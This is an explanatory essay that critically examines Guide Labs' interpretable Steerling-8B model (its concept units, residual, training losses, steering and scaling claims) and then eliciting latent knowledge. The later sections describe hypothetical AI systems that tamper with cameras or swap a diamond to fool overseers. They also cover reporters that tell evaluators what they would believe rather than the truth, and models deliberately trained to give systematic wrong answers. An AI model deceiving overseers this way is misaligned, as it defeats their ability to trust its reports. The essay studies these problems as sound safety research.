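| Cooking | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Unlabelled units | | | 2.6 |
| Residual | | | 0.7 |
| Total | | | 5.2 |

If a person sets "criminal trials" to 0 and keeps everything else fixed, the logit for "verdict" falls to 3.4, which makes the word about six times less likely relative to a token whose logit hasn't changed. But if the program then recomputes the residual from the same hidden state, the residual's contribution rises from 0.7 to 2.5 and the logit returns to 5.2. A concept intervention in this layer therefore works only if the residual stays fixed.

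### Why the sum is always exact

The residual is defined as whatever the other two parts leave over, so $\bar h$ always equals $h$. If the hidden state is (3, 1), the named part is (1, 0) and the unknown part is (1, 2), then the residual is (1, −1). If the named part were (−5, 4) instead, the residual would be (7, −5), and the sum would still be (3, 1). If someone replaced all the concept vectors with random numbers, the model would write exactly the same text. The breakdown of each logit would also still be exact, but the concept names in it would mean nothing.

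This makes Steerling-8B quite different from the original concept bottleneck, which computes its answer from the named units alone. With the residual, the whole hidden state still reaches the output layer, although Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* states that the module removes the direct path from the hidden state to the output. Guide Labs calls the residual a "small correction term" in its software notes, but the definition does not limit its size. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* more carefully warns that a dominant residual would leave the decomposition "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". Guide Labs kept the residual because a smaller test model predicted text clearly worse without it.

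Whether the named units carry anything useful therefore depends on training, which encourages them to do so through dropout and added losses. Dropout randomly sets parts of the residual to zero during training, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% in a shorter second run called mid-training. When part of the residual is missing, the model predicts better if the named and unlabelled units already contain the information.

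### Four losses

The main loss is the usual one for a diffusion language model. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_M$ the text with those positions hidden, it is the average surprise at the correct tokens:

$$L_{\text{LM}}=-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}\log p(x_t\,|\,x_M).$$

The concept loss compares the named units with the annotator's labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't indicate which tokens express the concept. Training therefore treats a label as met if any hidden token in the chunk activates the concept. With $k_{c,t}$ as the activation of concept $c$ at token $t$, the probability for the chunk is

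$$k_c^{\text{chunk}}=1-\prod_t(1-k_{c,t}),$$

and the loss over $n$ concepts, with labels $y_c$ of 0 or 1, is

$$L_{\text{concept}}=-\frac1n\sum_{c=1}^{n}\Big[y_c\log k_c^{\text{chunk}}+(1-y_c)\log\big(1-k_c^{\text{chunk}}\big)\Big].$$

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens give a chunk probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78. But activations of 0.03 at each of 100 tokens give 0.95, so a unit can satisfy a label without responding clearly to any particular word.

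Missing labels are another weakness. Mistral Small marked the concepts it found in a chunk and never marked any as absent, so the annotator's own training treats unmarked concepts as unknown. But the formula above counts an unmarked concept as absent. If the annotator labels a chunk "spaniels" and omits "dogs", the loss pushes the "dogs" unit down.

Steerling-8B's concept loss on new text was 0.002, but this is weak evidence of how well the units detect concepts. In Guide Labs' test, the annotator assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each chunk, so nearly all the labels were zeros. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0023.

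The reconstruction loss trains the unknown channel to supply what the named concepts lack. It computes the named part that the labels call for, $\hat k^{\text{GT}}=\sum_i y_iK_i$, subtracts it from the hidden state, and penalises the unknown part for missing the remainder:

$$L_{\text{rec}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}\big\|\hat u_t-(h_t-\hat k_t^{\text{GT}})\big\|^2.$$

The independence loss discourages the unknown channel from copying the named concepts. Let $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ contain the named and unknown parts at all hidden positions in a batch, after subtracting their averages, and let $d$ be the length of the hidden state. The loss is

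$$L_{\text{indep}}=\frac{\|\Psi^\top\Phi\|_F^2}{d^2(|M|-1)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squares of all the entries. This compares every coordinate of one part with every coordinate of the other. It can therefore detect an exact copy of a named concept, which the cosine penalty could miss, but like any covariance penalty it can overlook nonlinear dependence.

Training minimises the sum of all four losses, with equal weights. In the main run, the reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the unknown channel, not the named units. They can stop the unknown channel from duplicating "criminal trials", but they can't remove leakage from the "criminal trials" unit itself.

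### Withdrawing the true labels

The named units' activations are unreliable early in training, so Guide Labs began by replacing the model's named part $\hat k$ with $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$, which is computed from the annotator's labels. This also limits leakage, as in an independent bottleneck. But a model trained this way throughout would be unprepared for ordinary use, when it has only its own predictions.

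The share of replaced values fell from 100% to 50% during the first half of the main run, then to zero in mid-training. The unknown part followed a similar schedule, with the remainder $h-\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ instead of labels.

Guide Labs tested how much the labels matter, using smaller models. It had Mistral Small rate, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's name matched the tokens whose logits the concept's vector raised most. The average rating reached about 3.7 when half of the replacements continued, but leveled off near 2.6 when they ended during the main run. The models predicted text equally well in both cases, so training to predict text did little to keep the vectors matched to their names.

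People had to work out afterwards what the unlabelled units represented. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes units for British spelling, typing errors and "you" in six languages. Atlas tags chunks mainly by subject and style, which may be why such features of spelling and wording ended up in the unknown channel.

### Steering

To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept $c$, a program adds the concept's vector, scaled to length 1, to the hidden state at every position that the model has yet to fill:

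$$h_t\leftarrow h_t+\gamma e_c,\qquad e_c=\frac{K_c}{\|K_c\|}.$$

The program repeats this at every layer from a chosen one onwards. The strength $\gamma$ depends on the concept, because some vectors affect the output more than others. The program finds the token whose logit $e_c$ raises most and sets $\gamma$ so that the increase reaches a fixed target. If $e_c$ raises that logit by 0.5 at strength 1 and the target is 4, $\gamma$ is 8.

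Steering away from a concept takes an extra step. Subtracting a vector lowers the logits that it would have raised, but it also raises those that it would have lowered. For "academic and commercial publishing", this promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints". Guide Labs therefore combines a negative push on the hidden state with a correction to the logits that only ever lowers them:

$$\ell_v\leftarrow \ell_v-s\,\max(0,\;e_c\cdot W_v),$$

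where $s$ sets the strength of suppression.

Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that vectors found in a finished model are fragile and that using two together may not produce the sum of their separate effects. In Steerling-8B, concept contributions add exactly at the output layer. But steering also changes earlier layers, which aren't linear, so the effects of two concepts need not add in this model either.

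Steering initially worked poorly. For about a third of the concepts in a test after the main run, the named unit stayed near zero however strongly the program added its vector. Guide Labs' explanation was that the model had never been trained with added vectors, so it included four short phases of steering practice in mid-training, using text with concept labels for individual tokens. One loss, $-\log k_{c,t}$, fell as the named unit responded more strongly to its own vector. Another fell as the model gave a higher total probability to the concept's high-lift words. This second loss is 1.61 when the total is 0.2 and 0.51 when it is 0.6.

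Guide Labs evaluated steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral Small rated each generated passage from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main run, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
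| After main run, concept described in prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main run, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brings the concept into the text more strongly than prompting does, but it makes the writing worse, and prompting had the best combined score. Even after mid-training, steering only roughly matched what prompting had achieved with the earlier model. A fair comparison would require prompting the later model too, since it may also follow prompts better.

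The steering practice contributed less than the table might suggest. In a shorter experiment, mid-training without it already raised the concept score to 1.21, and adding it raised the score to 1.24. The practice improved the writing more, raising the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14.

Successful steering is also weaker evidence about the named units than it seems. Adding a vector to the final hidden state changes the logits even if the named unit doesn't respond to it, because the residual carries the change forward. The scores show that the concept vectors push the text towards their names, but not that the named units do this without steering.

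### Tests by outsiders

All of the evaluations above come from Guide Labs. Outsiders can run the model, and Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes doing so on a DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop computer. The article also explains how to calculate a concept's contribution to the output, but that calculation would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless.

In a forum post about the *Steerling-8B* release, an outside reader raised the most important doubt here, that training the activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable while the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The architecture rules out the most literal version, since an active named concept adds its vector to the sum that determines the logits. But the residual could cancel that contribution, or the concept's unit could represent something other than what its name describes.

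Outsiders could check for cancellation by setting named units to zero while the model writes ordinary text, holding the residual fixed, and seeing whether the text changes as expected from the units' names. They could check for leakage by comparing the units with fresh human labels. Neither test requires retraining the model, so outsiders could run both without the training code, which the February release didn't include.

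## What does the constraint cost, and how much work do the named concepts do?

Few companies would train models the way Steerling-8B was trained if it made them much less capable, even if every unit meant exactly what its name suggests. Gao and colleagues call this possible loss of capability an "alignment tax". Koh and colleagues' image bottlenecks, for example, lost 2 to 7 percentage points of accuracy when classifying birds.

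The loss could also grow with model size. A small language model may barely distinguish one kind of tax case from another, so it loses little if "tax law" is its only concept for them. A larger model can learn finer distinctions, and a list of concepts fixed before training may have no names for them.

The concept module takes up a smaller share of a larger model. If the list of concepts is fixed, the module grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while the main network grows with the number of layers times the square of that length. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the module makes up 89% of the model's parameters when the main network has 10 million, and about 4% in Steerling-8B.

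In December 2025, Guide Labs described interpretability as a "fixed tax". It had trained models of three sizes with and without the concept module, and at each size the two versions had nearly the same average score on five benchmarks throughout training. The 2026 paper reports a larger test of the claim.

### Four families of models

Guide Labs trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. It gave each of these four families four compute budgets, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). For each budget, it trained four to six model sizes, with less text for the larger models so that the total compute stayed about the same. It then estimated the lowest loss achievable with each budget $C$ and fitted a power law,

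$$L^*(C)=a\,C^{\alpha_L}.$$

A more negative exponent $\alpha_L$ means that the loss falls faster as compute increases. A second formula adds a limiting loss, $L_\infty$, which would remain even with unlimited parameters $P$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L(P,D)=L_\infty+\frac{A_P}{P^{\alpha}}+\frac{A_D}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The table gives the results, with 90% confidence intervals for the limiting loss.

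| Family | Loss exponent | Fall in loss per tenfold compute | Limiting loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 12.9% | 1.86 (1.52–1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 14.9% | 1.19 (0.49–1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11.5% | 2.66 (1.95–2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15.3% | 1.94 (0.14–2.47) |

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* concludes that the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount and that its performance penalty does not grow with scale. But the fit uses only one exponent per family, so the shift is fixed by construction. A fixed shift in the exponent is also different from a constant increase in loss. Taken literally, these numbers mean that models with concepts improve faster than plain ones and eventually overtake them, ending up with a loss about 0.7 nats lower.

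The paper argues against this interpretation because the concept list takes up most of the parameters of the smallest models, which raises their loss and makes the later improvement look steeper. That explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the evidence that the constraint raises loss by a fixed amount, because one effect that shrinks as small models get bigger could hide another that grows.

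The range of compute is also narrower than the three orders of magnitude the paper describes. The budgets it lists run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs for plain models, a factor of 17, and from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for models with concepts, a factor of 31. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs, 760 times the largest budget for plain models.

### Predicting the loss of Steerling-8B

The second formula, fitted to the small models with concepts, predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, and the measured loss was 2.72. The difference of 0.11 nats means the model gave the correct tokens about 10% less probability than predicted, on a geometric average. That is quite good for an extrapolation to about 250 times the compute. The power law without a limiting loss predicted about 2.25 nats.

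The prediction is useful to anyone planning a larger model with concepts, but it doesn't measure how much the concepts raise the loss. Guide Labs didn't train a plain 8-billion-parameter model on the same data, which it would have needed for that measurement. The limiting loss for plain diffusion models puts a bound on the increase, since a plain model can't do better than its limit. If that limit is 2.66, the central estimate, the increase at 8 billion parameters is at most 0.06 nats. If it is 1.95, the lower end of the interval, the increase could be as much as 0.77 nats. The experiment therefore can't show whether the increase is negligible or large at this size. It gives even less evidence about frontier models, because the paper reports no run at their size.

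### What a strict bottleneck would cost

It wouldn't be surprising if the constraint had only a small downside, because the residual lets the whole hidden state reach the output layer. Any downside has to come from the extra training losses, the measures that discourage use of the residual, or the computation the module needs.

Guide Labs trained a small test model, with 1.5 billion parameters in its main network, without a residual. Its loss was higher throughout training than that of the same model with a residual. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible of four continuations, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance. This is a single comparison at one size, but it's the closest thing to a direct test of whether the constraint weakens a model, and here it did. Even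 this model had unlabelled units, so one that had to predict through named concepts alone would probably do worse.

These results are hard to reconcile with the December 2025 post, which described a module without a residual and reported almost no loss of accuracy. In February 2026, Guide Labs also reported that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. That result is easier to explain, because training had repeatedly dropped parts of the residual and the finished model had learned to work without them. Multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss damage that shows up when a model predicts text.

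The scaling experiment kept the residual in every model with concepts. It therefore gives some evidence about how much adding a concept module hurts performance, but none about how the performance loss from a strict bottleneck changes with scale.

### Comparison with other models

The paper also compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, and states that they used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores in per cent. The first column covers all seven benchmarks, and the next two cover the general and mathematical ones separately. The last column gives scores after further training to follow instructions, on a partly different set of six benchmarks.

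| Model | All seven | Five general | Two mathematical | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 | 26.2 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 | 8.7 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 | 11.7 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 | 35.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 | 50.9 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 | 32.4 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 | 43.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B scores 6.2 points, or about 11%, below the other models' average of 57.8 on all seven benchmarks. That roughly matches the paper's description of "within approximately 10%". After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B scores 33.6 and the others average 45.4, a gap of 26%.

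Steerling-8B scores higher overall than LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but only because of mathematics. On the five general benchmarks, it has the lowest average of all seven models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 14.0% to 44.4% during mid-training, which included about 16 billion tokens of mathematical text. This choice of data probably explains its lead over the two older models.

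We can't attribute the low general scores to the concept module either. Guide Labs traced part of the trouble in the main run to a training schedule that hid too much of the text. During that run, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak, then recovered after Guide Labs changed the schedule. The models also differ in training data and compute. The comparison shows that a model with a concept module can be reasonably capable, but not how capable it would have been without one.

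### The share of the named concepts

To measure how much the module contributes to predictions, Guide Labs splits the logit of each token $y$ into a named part, an unknown part and a residual, and computes

$$\frac{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|}{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|+|\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}.$$

This "concept contribution" averages 0.876 for Steerling-8B, and 0.893 after instruction tuning. Both figures include the 101,196 unlabelled units, so they don't measure the contribution of the named concepts alone.

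In the earlier invented example, the logit for "verdict" was the sum of 1.9 from named concepts, 2.6 from unlabelled units and 0.7 from the residual. The concept contribution is (1.9 + 2.6) / 5.2 = 0.87, and the named concepts' share is 1.9 / 5.2 = 0.37. If the named concepts had contributed 0.1 and the unlabelled units 4.4, the concept contribution would still be 0.87, but the named concepts' share would be 0.02.

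The paper doesn't report the named concepts' share separately, so from the average of 0.876 alone, it could be anywhere between zero and 0.876. The unlabelled units are trained to supply whatever the labelled concepts leave out, and four times as many of them can contribute at each position. In a test on the smaller model, compressing the unlabelled units' vectors lowered the concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, though the list of named concepts stayed the same. This suggests that the unlabelled units account for a substantial part of the 0.876, perhaps most of it. Anyone with the released model can settle this by computing the three parts separately on ordinary text.

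The formula also does not distinguish parts that reinforce each other from parts that cancel out. If the named part adds 5 to a logit, the unknown part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 2, the concept contribution is 10 / 12 = 0.83, even though the net result comes entirely from the residual.

A more direct test would remove the named part and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Guide Labs reported such a test for the residual, but neither the February post nor the paper includes one for the named concepts.

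### How good is a concept loss of 0.002?

Since nearly all concepts are absent from any given chunk, Steerling-8B's concept loss means little until it is compared with a guess. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability $p$, equal to the overall share of positive labels, would have a loss of

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The annotator that supplied the training labels assigned about 8.3 concepts per chunk, which makes $p$ 0.00024 and gives the loss from guessing of 0.0023 mentioned earlier. The first stage of labelling produced 10 to 15 tags per chunk, but several tags can belong to the same concept. If each chunk had 15 concepts, $p$ would be 15 / 33,732, or 0.00044, and the loss from guessing would be 0.0039, about twice Steerling-8B's loss.

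The reported 0.002 is rounded, so the actual loss could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.0025. It may be better than the guess or slightly worse.

A better guess would still ignore the text but use each concept's own frequency. If 1% of the concepts accounted for half of all labels, guessing the average frequency for that 1% and for the rest separately would give a loss of 0.0019. The real frequencies are very uneven, so the named units may do no better than such a guess.

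The February post offers better evidence. It reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts in new text, where guessing would normally give 50%. If this is an average over concepts, the typical unit responds more strongly to chunks with its label than to chunks without it.

For rare concepts, though, even a good AUC allows many false alarms. At this AUC, a unit with a typical threshold might flag 80% of the chunks that contain a concept and 5% of those that don't. A concept of average frequency appears in about 245 of every million chunks. The unit would correctly flag about 196 of these and wrongly flag about 50,000 others. Someone searching for text about a particular danger would have to read roughly 250 wrong results for every right one. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more chunks that contain the concept.

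### Do the concepts improve with scale?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that models become easier to understand as they grow, because four measures of interpretability improved with compute. It fitted curves to these measures in the small diffusion models and used the curves to predict the measures for Steerling-8B. One set of curves used only total compute, while another used parameter count and training tokens separately.

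| Measure | Better when | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match of names to tokens (1–5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The paper emphasises that the independence loss was lower than predicted from compute. But it was two and a half times as high as the other prediction, which came from a curve that had fitted the small models better. That curve explained 94% of the variation in their independence losses, compared with 75% for the compute curve.

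An independence loss of 1.55 is hard to interpret. The measure adds up squared covariances between the named and unknown parts, so halving every value in the named part would cut the loss to a quarter without making the two parts any more independent. Because it relies on covariance, it also misses nonlinear dependence.

Guide Labs defends the linear measure by arguing that the output layer is linear, so only linear overlap affects how the contributions to a logit add up. That is a reasonable argument for using the measure to track contributions at the output layer, but it doesn't establish whether the unlabelled units carry information that people would expect to find only in the named concepts.

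The match between names and tokens is the most informative of the four because it measures what each concept's vector does. Mistral Small's average rating of 3.77 out of 5 suggests that many vectors promote suitable words, but it doesn't show how often those vectors contribute to a prediction.

These measures didn't steadily improve as Steerling-8B trained. During the main run, the concept loss fell early and then rose slowly, and the independence loss rose sharply in the final third. Mid-training lowered the independence loss from 1.91 to 1.55, but instruction tuning raised it to 2.86. The paper gives no firm explanation.

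### The cost of labels

At ten seconds per chunk, labelling the training text by hand would have taken about 31 million hours, or 15,000 years of full-time work.

Machine labelling was much cheaper. The paper doesn't say how much compute it took, so this estimate relies on a rule of thumb: running a network takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Guide Labs' annotator has about 0.6 billion parameters, so running it on 1.5 trillion tokens took roughly 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 2.4% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B. Tagging the initial 44 million chunks with the much larger Mistral Small took additional compute, as did the 38 million ratings that Guide Labs used to check the labels.

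Better labels would have taken far more compute. Running Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, on the whole corpus would have taken at least 7.2 × 10²² FLOPs, nearly as much as training Steerling-8B. This helps to explain why Guide Labs used a small annotator for most of the work, even though its labels were less relevant. Labeling would add proportionally less compute when training a larger model, because the compute needed to label a token doesn't depend on the size of the model that learns from it. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the small annotator would add about 0.2% to the training compute, and Mistral Small about 8%.

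### Who uses the method?

The largest model known to use this method is Steerling-8B. Guide Labs, a start-up, raised $9 million in its first major funding round, according to Classmethod. In June 2026, it opened Clarity, a platform that lets invited users explore and steer Steerling-8B as a research preview.

The August 2026 paper describes earlier models with built-in interpretability as much smaller than Steerling-8B. It presents a frontier-grade version as feasible but does not claim that one exists. Nothing in this work indicates that a leading laboratory has adopted the method, but these laboratories disclose little about how they train their models, so some may have tried it privately.

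## Does a labelled variable track the world or the labeller's judgement?

Steerling-8B learned its named concepts from an annotator that imitates Mistral Small's tags, so its "tax law" unit responds, at best, to text that Mistral Small would tag as tax law. This hardly matters for a topic, because text that competent readers call tax law is nearly always about tax law. It matters more for a physical finding such as "bone spur". A unit that predicts radiologists' labels perfectly might represent the spur itself, or only what a radiologist would write after looking at the X-ray. These differ when a knee has a spur that radiologists would miss, which is when people would most want a second opinion.

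### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses this problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the start of a camera recording and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system carries out the plan whose predicted recording looks best to people. Some recordings will look good because the diamond is safe, and others because the plan swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. To predict those other recordings correctly, the predictor generally has to represent the swap or the tampering somewhere in its internal state. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting that information out.

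The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer. A labelled unit is a reporter for a single question. Christiano and colleagues describe two things a reporter could learn. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the diamond's location into a yes or no. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted recording to compute what a person would conclude from them. The table compares a unit of each kind, where 1 means "the diamond is there".

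| Situation | What people conclude | Fact unit | Judgement unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | There | 1 | 1 |
| A robber carries the diamond out in full view | Gone | 0 | 0 |
| A robber takes it and covers the lens with a crooked photograph | Gone | 0 | 0 |
| A robber swaps it for a perfect fake | There | 0 | 1 |
| The diamond is safe, but a faulty camera shows an empty pedestal | Gone | 1 | 0 |

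People can label the first three cases correctly, and both units fit those labels. The units differ in the last two cases, where someone watching the camera would give the wrong label. In the labelled data, "the diamond is there" and "people would think the diamond is there" are perfectly correlated. With foot length and height, researchers could at least look for the rare exceptions and label them.

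Predictable labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because they favour the judgement unit. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and a fake fools them in 10. A fact unit's output doesn't match those 10 labels, so even at the best confidence, 99%, its total loss is about 56 nats. A judgement unit that predicts when people will be fooled can have a loss close to zero. If the 10 mistakes were typing errors, neither unit could predict them.

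### Correct labels still allow both

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this into a theorem. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. If the question concerns a variable $Y$ and the system observes $o$, the answer $y$ is honest when

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y\,|\,o)\ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y'\,|\,o)\quad\text{for every } y',$$

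where $A$ is the system's model. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer that the evaluator would find most probable. Suppose the evaluator never makes a mistake during training but would make one in some other situation. An honest system and a simulator can then both earn full reward in training, so a training method that is indifferent between systems with optimal answers may produce either. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the system can learn to predict them, every system with optimal answers is a simulator.

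This resembles the impossibility theorem for unlabelled data, where many sets of variables remained equally good even with infinitely many pictures. Here, at least two candidates remain equally good even with unlimited correct labels on the cases people can check. A modest number of ordinary labels could settle the earlier problem, but settling this one requires labels that people can't give.

The two theorems also share a limitation, which is that an inductive bias could get around them. Friedl and colleagues' result covers only methods that don't favour one system over another when their answers are equally good. A method that examines internal variables could favour one, and so could ordinary training, if facts happen to be easier for networks to learn than human judgements. The theorem proves that a simulator is possible but doesn't show that it is likely.

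### Making the judgement harder to learn

Christiano and colleagues looked for a preference that would always work. They played a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a conceivable case where it fails. One such case was enough to reject the method. They chose this demanding standard because they feared that methods that work on today's systems might fail suddenly on more capable ones.

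One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. An operator who deliberately exploits number 9 can label the result correctly, while an observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will be fooled. A unit that copies the observer would then get the label wrong. The breaker responds with a unit that simulates an observer who checks all 100. This unit fits the operator's labels as well as the fact unit does, but it still fails if the system exploits some property of transistors that nobody has discovered. If people do more science with AI help, the unit has to simulate a more knowledgeable observer, but training a network may still find such properties more efficiently than any process that also explains them to people.

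Another proposal is to penalise complexity. This favours the fact unit as long as translating one concept is simpler than modelling how people draw conclusions from recordings, which the judgement unit has to do. But as the predictor grows, the translation may become more complex, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor represents the vault in terms of fields and particles, translating that into "the diamond is there" could be more complex than imitating a person.

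A penalty on computing time is more likely to work, because a fact unit can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues didn't fully rule this out, but they objected that the training cases might not contain problems hard enough for the saved work to matter.

The Alignment Research Center, which had published the original report, ran a contest for further ideas in 2022. Its *ELK prize results* include a family of proposals that try to recognise a human simulator by its contents. For example, one could test whether the reporter's internal values help another model predict what people will believe, and penalise the reporter if they help. But an honest reporter's values would help too, because people usually believe the truth about cases they can see clearly.

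### Confining the model to human categories

One prize-winning contest entry proposed a design similar to a concept bottleneck. The reporter sees the first part of the recording, and a second network asks it questions in ordinary language. The second network must then predict the rest from the answers alone. Suppose a robber hangs a convincing picture in front of the lens, and the picture later tears. If the reporter gives only what a person would believe at the start, it will leave out the picture, and the second network will fail to predict the tear. Training should therefore favour honest answers, because they lead to better predictions.

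The first objection is leakage. With four ways to phrase each answer, ten answers can carry about a million different messages, whatever they appear to mean. The second network could also ask what the input was and have the reporter describe the recording in detail, which would bypass the human categories altogether. The entry suggested penalising long or unusual answers, but this also limits how much legitimate information gets through. The second objection is that only later consequences push the reporter towards honesty. If the picture never tears and nothing else in the recording depends on it, the reporter can leave it out without harming the predictions.

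Confinement also assumes that human categories are good enough for prediction. Christiano and colleagues consider the possibility that they aren't, the ontology mismatch mentioned at the start. Some mismatches are harmless. If a predictor records what is at every point in space, a simple program can check whether the diamond's coordinates lie inside the vault or inside a robber's bag. Others are harder to translate into human terms. A system might forecast events from principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs. In the worst case, none of the best predictor's internal variables corresponds to a familiar category, and they don't combine into one in any way people would recognise.

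Suppose that on 10% of nights a fault in the vault's memory chips unlocks the door, and that the fault follows a voltage pattern nobody has a concept for. An unconfined model could learn the pattern and predict exactly which nights are dangerous. A confined model can only assign a 10% probability every night, which gives no useful warning and makes its log loss 0.33 nats per night higher on average. One advantage of the restriction is that a system that can't represent the pattern can't plan around it, but this wouldn't stop a robber who had an unconfined model.

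An unknown channel would let the voltages through, but it could equally carry the diamond's true location while the labelled unit carried what people would think. The whole model would then predict well and fit every label, but the unit named "the diamond is there" would still be wrong about the perfect fake.

Friedl and colleagues set ontology mismatch aside by assuming that the system and its developers use the same variables. They point out that without this assumption, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be. For example, if nothing in the model corresponds to "diamond", the model has no belief about diamonds to report.

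### Would a good model share human abstractions?

Some alignment researchers expect severe mismatches to be uncommon. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world largely determines which summaries are useful. For example, predicting that a tree will still be standing tomorrow, or that a car will stop if it hits the trunk, doesn't require tracking every leaf. Any system that has to predict many such things with limited resources should therefore end up with something like the concept "tree". This extends an idea Bengio and colleagues mentioned in 2012, that people have words for clusters that really exist in the data. If the hypothesis is right, researchers can train a model without forcing their categories on it and then learn to interpret the concepts it has formed.

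Critics accept this hypothesis more readily for trees and dogs than for everything people care about. A model learns only the abstractions that are useful for its task, so a system trained to drive may have no concept of a plane overhead. A model may also contain several overlapping versions of a concept that each roughly fit the human word, and it may store facts in a less unified way than the hypothesis suggests. Researchers used ROME, a technique for editing single facts, to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in a language model. The model then wrote about the tower as if it were in Rome, but prompts about Rome didn't lead it to mention the tower.

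Even a strong version of the hypothesis would leave the diamond problem unsolved. The hypothesis suggests that the model contains a variable for the diamond's location. But human belief is also a useful abstraction, so a model that predicts people's behaviour is likely to represent what they believe as well. A unit trained on people's labels could connect to that variable instead of the one for the diamond's actual location.

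Chess offers a limited test of whether capable systems keep human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which matter more for its playing strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%. The network seems to represent a position in something like human terms at first, and less so in later layers. But low accuracy doesn't prove that a concept is gone, since the deeper layers could encode it in a form that's harder to read.

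### From easy cases to hard ones

Researchers can test whether training on checkable cases picks out the fact if they know the answers to the "uncheckable" cases and withhold them. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using models they had deliberately made unreliable. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, giving 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 37 + 15 = 52 and accepts 37 + 15 = 62.

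Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on the models' internal values, using only Alice's easiest questions. Such a probe could learn either which answer is correct or which answer the model will give, because the two agree whenever Alice is in the prompt. They then tested the probes on Bob's hardest questions, where the two usually disagree.

The best probe predicted the correct answers with an AUC of 0.79. Probes trained on Bob's own labels scored 0.53, and probes trained with correct labels on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about three quarters of the difference between them. It recovered 89% when the test questions weren't harder than the training questions. Two methods that used labels only to decide which end of a direction meant "true" recovered 54%.

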